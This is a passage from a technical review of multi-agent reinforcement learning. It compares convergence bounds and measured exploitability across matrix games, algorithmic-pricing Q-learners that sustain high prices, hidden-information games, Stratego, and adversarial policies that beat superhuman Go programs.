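The table compares how the bounds grow as ε shrinks. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out.

| Result | Games | Which policies are close | Training needed | Factor to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | zero-sum | the slow player's, on average over the run | 1/ε^12.5 episodes | 5,800 |
| Cai and colleagues | zero-sum | both players' current policies | just over 1/ε⁹ rounds | over 512 |
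| Zhang | zero-sum | both players' current policies | 1/ε⁴ rounds | 16 |
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact gradients | potential | all players', at some point in the run | 1/ε² updates | 4 |
| Leonardos and colleagues, estimated gradients | potential | all players', at some point in the run | 1/ε⁶ updates | 64 |
| Ding and colleagues, linear estimates | potential | all players', at some point in the run | 1/ε⁵ samples | 32 |

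Four sources of error account for most of this cost.

Payoffs of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the average of m independent payoffs has a standard error of at most 1/(2√m). This bound is 0.05 for 100 samples and 0.025 for 400. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, even for a single agent estimating one average payoff.

Agents learn nothing about states they do not reach. The bound of Leonardos and colleagues therefore depends on D, the largest ratio between the share of time some policy spends in a state and the chance that an episode starts there. If episodes start in a state 1% of the time and some policy can stay there almost permanently, D is close to 100, and the bound contains D², which is then close to 10,000. Etesami's bounds do not contain a ratio like D. Random exploration helps agents reach such states and try every action, but it also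 keeps them from playing an exact equilibrium. If two players in the matching game aim for left but choose at random 5% of the time, each could gain 0.095 by always choosing left.

In matching pennies, when the players learn at different speeds, the slow player stays within about √(η₁/η₂) of equilibrium, where η₁ and η₂ are the slow and fast step sizes. To halve this distance with η₂ fixed, the slow player must take steps a quarter as large, so it needs four times as many steps to correct the same initial error.

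**Entropy bonus.** An entropy bonus of weight τ helps the players settle but changes where they settle. By the bound given earlier for zero-sum games, with two actions per player and γ = 0.9, a weight of 0.01 can leave an error of up to 0.14. Lowering τ reduces this error but slows learning. Zhang's algorithm has a similar trade-off, but uses a log barrier instead, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches 0. The step size for its value updates, the slowest in the algorithm, shrinks with the fourth power of the penalty's weight.

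### The unavoidable part of the cost

Getting close to an equilibrium is hard partly because a player at equilibrium often gives its opponent nothing to learn from. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a family of one-state zero-sum games. The table gives the probability that player 1 loses 1 to player 2, where e is a small number that player 1 does not know.

| | Left | Right |
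|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2's only equilibrium policy is to choose left half the time, whatever e is. Against that policy, top and bottom both lose half the time, so player 1 learns nothing about e. But player 1's equilibrium policy depends on e. Suppose e is either +0.01 or −0.01. If player 2 chooses left with probability 1/2 + d, top loses with probability 1/2 + d/3 − 2de. Top's probability of losing then differs by 0.04d between the two games. In general, player 1 needs about 1/(4d²e²) rounds of playing top to tell the two games apart reliably.

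- If player 2 always chooses left, so that d = 1/2, this is 1/e². Player 1 needs 2,500 rounds for e = 0.02 and 10,000 for e = 0.01, or four times the data for half the error.
- If player 2 must stay within about e of its equilibrium policy, so that d = e, it is 1/(4e⁴). Player 1 needs about 1.6 million rounds for e = 0.02 and 25 million for e = 0.01, or 16 times the data.

Fiegel and colleagues use this to prove that if player 1 never sees player 2's actions, no learning rule can guarantee a root-mean-square exploitability below t^(−1/4)/236 after t rounds in all of these games. A one-state game is a Markov game, so no rule can do better in Markov games in general, and Zhang's rate of t^(−1/4) is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The constant in the theorem is small, so the minimum it implies is only about 320 rounds for an error of 0.001 and about 3 million for 0.0001.

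The 1/ε⁴ sample requirement applies to players who must keep their current policies close to equilibrium while they learn without seeing each other's actions. Players who can see those actions can estimate the payoff table directly and need only about 1/ε² samples. Players who explore freely and use their average policies at the end also need only about 1/ε² samples, at least in one-state games, where averaging is valid.

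## How close do trained agents come in practice?

The gap between trained agents and an equilibrium ranges from almost zero in small matrix games to nearly the largest possible in Go. Go programs that play better than any human have lost almost every game to opponents trained to beat them. The reported gap also depends on how hard the researchers searched for a better response.

### Measuring exploitability

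To measure exploitability, researchers freeze the trained policies and look for the best response to each one. In a small game, a program can find these responses exactly by solving one MDP per player. This requires covering every position that can arise, so it is infeasible for games as large as Go.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced the exact calculation with a fresh agent that trains against the frozen policy, using reinforcement learning and search. In small games, the result converged to the exact exploitability. In large games, the fresh agent learned to exploit both weak and strong players, including an AlphaZero-style agent, which learns board games by playing against itself. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* applied the same idea to five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game.

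A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. If a player in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time, a perfect opponent always makes the winning choice against heads and gains 0.2 per round on average. An exploiter that makes that choice 90% of the time gains 0.16, and one that still chooses at random gains 0. A large gain therefore proves that the policy is exploitable, but a small gain may only mean that the exploiter trained badly.

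Match results are even weaker evidence. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Those humans didn't find a strategy that wins more than half the time, but a trained exploiter might. Results can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that beats every known opponent can still have a weakness that none of them exploits.

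### Independent learners that set prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two independent learners set the prices of competing products. In each period, each agent picks one of 15 prices. The agents remember the previous period's prices, so the state is one of 15 × 15 = 225 price pairs. The two chosen prices determine both agents' profits and the next state, which makes this a fully observed general-sum Markov game. The discount factor is 0.95.

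Each agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of 3,375 estimated values, one for each price in each state, and after each period it updates the value for the price it just chose in that state. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In the main experiment, the chance of a random price falls to about 1.8% after a million periods. Training stops when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Across the settings tested, training typically took 400,000 to several million periods.

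Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with their main settings. On average, the agents captured 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over the one-shot equilibrium. In 50.5% of sessions, each agent's policy was a best response to the other's along the prices the pair actually charged. The average loss from not best-responding was 0.2% over all sessions, which works out to about 0.4% over the sessions that were not in equilibrium. Pairs that settled on constant prices were in equilibrium 67% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that alternated between two price combinations and 2.5% for pairs with longer cycles.

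This is an equilibrium only in the states that occur during play. Over all 225 states, the average loss was 1.8%, and the agents very rarely reached a stationary Nash equilibrium.

### Did the agents learn to punish, or fail to explore?

High prices can persist because each agent has learned that the other would respond to a price cut, or because neither has discovered that cutting its price would be profitable. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) groups the literature by these two explanations.

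Calvano and colleagues argued that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. They froze the agents' policies and forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the agents had no memory, and so could not punish, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

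*Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who in 2023 attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. The paper also gives conditions under which Q-learning firms lock in high prices once experimentation ends, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a finding that Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. Prices also depend on feedback. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, memoryless Q-learners reach competitive prices if they see what every price would have earned, and higher prices if they see only the profit from the price they chose.

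Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a stricter test of the frozen policies. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same environment for two million periods each, then fixed one agent at a time and solved the other's 225-state MDP exactly. Switching to the best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so. In five more pairs, trained until they met a stability rule like the original one, the average gain was 10.4%. Longer training seems to narrow the gap, though this rests on only five pairs.

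These gains are far above the 0.2% reported in 2020, mainly because the two studies count different deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier figure as the loss from choosing one wrong price on the usual path and then returning to the old policy. This reading fits Calvano and colleagues' description of solving a system of linear equations, since the equations for a full best response contain a maximum and are not linear.

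The two-state game shows how much this can matter. Suppose player 1 made the choices in both states, keeping in state 1 and sending in state 2. It would earn 4 from state 1. Sending once would earn only 3/4 × 3 = 2.25, because player 1 would return to state 1 immediately. No single change on its usual path would help, but sending in state 1 and keeping in state 2 would earn 9. Small losses can also add up. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that lost 1.8% at every step could lose up to about 36% in total.

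Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut is usually unprofitable, as it was in 92% of their pairs. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*. In 914 pairs, the policies led back to the same prices or price cycle from all 225 states, so prices would have returned to their high level after any disturbance. When agents played a scripted opponent that cooperates until undercut, 77% undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

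Some learning algorithms can reach a collusive equilibrium, despite these test results. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies more advanced algorithms in the same kind of environment. In some runs, these algorithms reached high prices with mutual best responses, much faster than the Q-learners of 2020.

### Games with hidden information

The largest exact comparison of learning methods uses games in which players don't see the whole state. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, a player sees its own marks but discovers an opponent's mark only by trying to play on the same square. A policy in these games has to depend on the player's information state, meaning everything the player has seen and done so far, whereas in a fully observed Markov game it can depend on the state alone.

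If we freeze one player's policy in a hidden-information game, the other still faces a single-agent problem, so exploitability means the same thing as in a Markov game. But a player may have to randomise so that its moves don't reveal what it knows, while fully observed zero-sum games in which players take turns always have deterministic optimal policies. Shapley's iteration also doesn't apply directly, because the value of an information state depends on how the opponent plays in the states that lead there. Hidden-information games therefore test whether learners can find the right mixture of actions, as Markov games with simultaneous moves do, but results from them are weaker evidence about fully observed turn-taking games like Go.

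*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exact exploitability for five such games in about 30 to 90 seconds. The games are Liar's Dice and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, a connection game on a three-by-three board. Each has between 6 and 27 million information states.

The study compared two groups of methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network directly to raise its own reward, with a limit on the size of each update and a bonus for randomising. The three tested were PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The specialised methods adapt algorithms that provably find equilibria in smaller games:

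- NFSP learns to best-respond to the average of past play.
- PSRO keeps adding best responses to a growing set of policies.
- ESCHER reduces a player's regret at each information state.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested R-NaD, which pulls the policy towards an earlier copy of itself.

For each of the 35 combinations of game and method, the study tested 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. This made 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The policy-gradient methods did best overall and performed about equally well. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive.

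PSRO did badly in most of the games. In the version of Dark Hex where a player who chooses an occupied cell loses their turn, the median PSRO setting had an exploitability of 1, meaning a perfect opponent would win every game. In classical Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, some PSRO runs found an equilibrium.

Even the better methods remained clearly exploitable. In a separate check, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in the turn-losing version of Dark Hex. Rudolph and colleagues average exploitability over the two roles and score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so a value of 0.20 in a game without draws means that the best opponent would win 60% of games. Algorithms that store separate probabilities for every information state and sweep through the whole game reached 0.0004 and 0.0006 in the same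 two games after 512 sweeps, more than 300 times lower than MMD.

The turn-losing version of Dark Hex has 27 million information states, so a run of 10 million steps leaves at least 63% of them unvisited, and the network has to generalise to those. Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling at 10 million steps for every method, so the results do not show the lowest exploitability the methods can reach.

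The paper lists other limits of the comparison. Four of the five games are similar, and it tests only one version of each specialised family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose each new policy by how much it would reduce the exploitability of the whole set of policies. They report lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods, in far fewer rounds.

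### How the training target affects progress

The weight given to the bonus for randomising had a large effect in the 2025 comparison. On average, policy-gradient methods did best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who kept the defaults may have concluded that these methods don't work in adversarial games when only the setting was wrong.

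A high weight also causes problems because it rewards the policy for using bad actions. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players must walk across a grid to the square for their chosen move. A player who is not on one of these squares when time runs out forfeits, which is worse than losing, and most walks end in a forfeit. With a bonus that started strong and shrank steadily, the agent failed to learn for about 7 million steps. By the time it had learned to avoid forfeits, the bonus was too weak to keep it mixing moves, and it ended up playing one move almost every time.

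Maidment and colleagues instead pulled the policy towards a running average of its own recent network weights. The agent gradually stopped forfeiting, the average followed, and exploitability was low by 2 million steps. The agent still cycled, but in small loops near the equilibrium. The averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one, and Straka and colleagues also found that their averaged network was consistently stronger. These findings are empirical and come without a guarantee.

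Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, studied a similar moving target. Its matrix-game experiments allow an exact comparison, using the sum of both players' possible gains after 5,000 updates:

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed uniform target | Moving average as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1.999 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Random game with 10 × 10 actions | 2.522 | 0.1207 | 0.0028 |

In plain self-play, the policies cycle and end almost as exploitable as they can be. With a fixed target, the policy is pulled toward a uniform mixture. That mixture is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, so the pull does not move the policy away from equilibrium there. In the random game, the equilibrium is not uniform, and because the pull never disappears, it keeps the policy from reaching the equilibrium.

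A moving target can also fail if it lags too far behind the policy. In one of Savcı's neural-network experiments, the target was a copy of the policy, replaced at fixed intervals. No run collapsed into a policy that the exploiter could beat when the copy was replaced every 100 updates, but 55% did when it was replaced every 800.

Savcı then ran the methods on four fully observed, turn-taking board games. Each policy trained for 1,000 updates, or 10,000 in Hex. A new opponent then trained for 400 updates against the frozen policy. The table gives the opponent's win rate, averaged over eight seeds.

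| Game | Plain self-play | Moving average as target |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Othello | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Hex, 11 × 11 board | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, is the exception. Plain self-play improved steadily there, with the opponent's win rate falling from 0.52 after 250 updates to 0.35 after 500 and 0.28 after 1,000. There was no cycling for the moving target to correct, and the plain policy also beat the regularised one in direct play. In Hex, neither method produced a policy that could defend itself. All these win rates are lower bounds, and a stronger opponent might well exceed the 0.43 in Connect Four.

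### Superhuman Go programs and their adversaries

Go programs can be very strong and still be highly exploitable. Go is a fully observed zero-sum Markov game, provided the state includes earlier positions, which the rules forbid players to repeat. Since the players also take turns, the programs don't need to learn to bluff.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries trained against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, running at superhuman strength. The adversaries won more than 97% of games, although they did not play Go well. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a 97% win rate gives an average score of 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94, assuming the adversary played both colours equally often. In the main attack, KataGo forms a group of stones in a loop and fails to detect that the adversary is about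 to capture it. Human experts can learn the attack, and it also worked against other superhuman programs without further training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training games. The resulting network no longer lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. A different adversary won 91% of games by inducing KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo could not recapture because that would have repeated an earlier position. This attack weakened when KataGo searched more positions per move, but another adversary, which used the loop attack, beat a May 2024 network in 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions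 per move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. Each new version of the program learned to beat the adversaries it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions then beat the final program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the program. The program searched 512 positions per move in these games, and Tseng and colleagues consider 64 enough for superhuman play. Searching more positions made the program harder to beat.

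The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes a board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached professional strength, but loop attacks still beat it, so convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely face the positions that expose its errors. Similarly, the pricing agents had poor policies in states they had stopped visiting.

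### Stratego and other games too large for an exact test

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, then move them while most of the opponent's pieces stay hidden. DeepMind (2022) reported that the play of its Stratego program, DeepNash, converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. The public evidence was an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on an online platform, which measures strength against the people who played there. In the exact tests of 2025, DeepNash's method, R-NaD, usually left more exploitability than ordinary policy-gradient methods, though the tests ran at a much smaller scale than DeepMind used.

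Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program, learns from scratch by self-play and searches for better moves during a game. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes the program's main innovation as coordinating the bonus for randomising with the size of the policy updates. Both start large and shrink during training. Early on, the strong bonus keeps the policy from cycling, and the smaller updates later help keep it stable as the bonus weakens.

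*Student of Games* (2021) measured how search affects exploitability in two small games, Leduc poker (a simplified form of poker) and a reduced version of the board game Scotland Yard. Exploitability fell with more training steps, and it fell further when the program searched more before each move. Exploitability can be measured reliably in these games because they are small. For Stratego and Generals.io, results against people are evidence of strong play, but the distance to equilibrium remains unknown.

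### Three causes of the remaining gap

A gap can persist because training was too short, the learning process cycles or moves toward the wrong point, or the network cannot represent a better policy. Depending on the cause, the gap should respond differently to a change in the experiment.

| Cause | Change to make | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Train longer, with everything else fixed | Exploiter's win rate in Animal Shogi fell from 0.52 to 0.28 |
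| Cycling or a wrong target | Change the target, with the same budget | Exploitability in the random matrix game fell from 2.522 to 0.0028 |
| Limits of the network | Change the network, with the same training method | Go programs remained open to loop attacks |

Training curves help separate the first two causes. If exploitability keeps falling, as it did for the methods in the 2025 comparison, more training should help. A curve that stays flat or goes up and down suggests cycling or a bad target. It can also mean the agent lacks the experience it needs. The pricing agents almost stop experimenting, so a million more periods would give them little information about untried prices. Researchers can test for this by restarting exploration or starting some games from neglected states. In Go, such training removed the known weaknesses but not the new ones.

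Averaging past policies can also show whether the players are circling an equilibrium. If they are, the averaged policy is much closer to equilibrium than the current one. This test is exact in one-state games. In games with several states, averaging has to be done by picking one past policy at random and playing it for the whole game.

A policy known to be good can help show whether an agent is limited by its capacity or by how it learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the pricing agents this way by writing punishment strategies by hand and storing them in the same 225-state table. The strategies worked, so the table was not the obstacle. For Dark Hex, researchers could train the 2025 study's network to copy the nearly exact solution and then compute the copy's exploitability. If it were still 0.20, the network would be too limited, and if it were near 0.001, the fault would lie in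 how the agent learned. The network has three layers of 512 units and about half a million weights, so it cannot store a separate choice for each of 27 million information states. The published comparison does not show whether it can find a pattern that covers them, because every method used the same network.

Replacing the network in Go was less conclusive. Both designs learned through self-play, so the experiment could not show whether the cause was a limit shared by both designs or a fault in the training. The Hex result is also ambiguous. Savcı attributes the failure to the learner's lack of search, but a larger network or much longer training might also have helped.

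### Is low exploitability the right aim?

Low exploitability protects a player against every opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in games with more players. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player whose coin differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three flip fair coins, each averages 0 and no one can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is 0. If two of them switch to always showing heads, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average, even though it has kept its equilibrium policy.

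Programs can also play well against several opponents, where equilibrium offers no such guarantee. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Pluribus, a poker program, defeated professionals in six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. This is evidence that Pluribus is strong against skilled humans, but it doesn't measure how far its strategy is from an equilibrium.

When a game has many equilibria, agents trained separately may fail to coordinate, as in the matching game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing agents from different training runs without further training. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In an earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, agents could coordinate with new partners only after further learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews similar evidence that collusion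 breaks down when agents face new opponents.

Low exploitability also doesn't necessarily benefit people outside the game. Two pricing agents that have learned a stable way to keep prices high are closer to equilibrium than two that have missed profitable price cuts, but customers gain nothing from this. Across the settings in the 2020 experiments, extra profit and equilibrium play had a weak positive correlation of 0.12.

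The objection is correct about what exploitability leaves out, but unlike average rewards, exploitability shows whether an agent could do better against the others as they now play. For games with more than two players or many equilibria, researchers can also test agents with unfamiliar partners, check for joint deviations by several players, and compare payoffs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose running such tests on pricing systems before deployment, including new pairings, scripted opponents and a search for profitable deviations.
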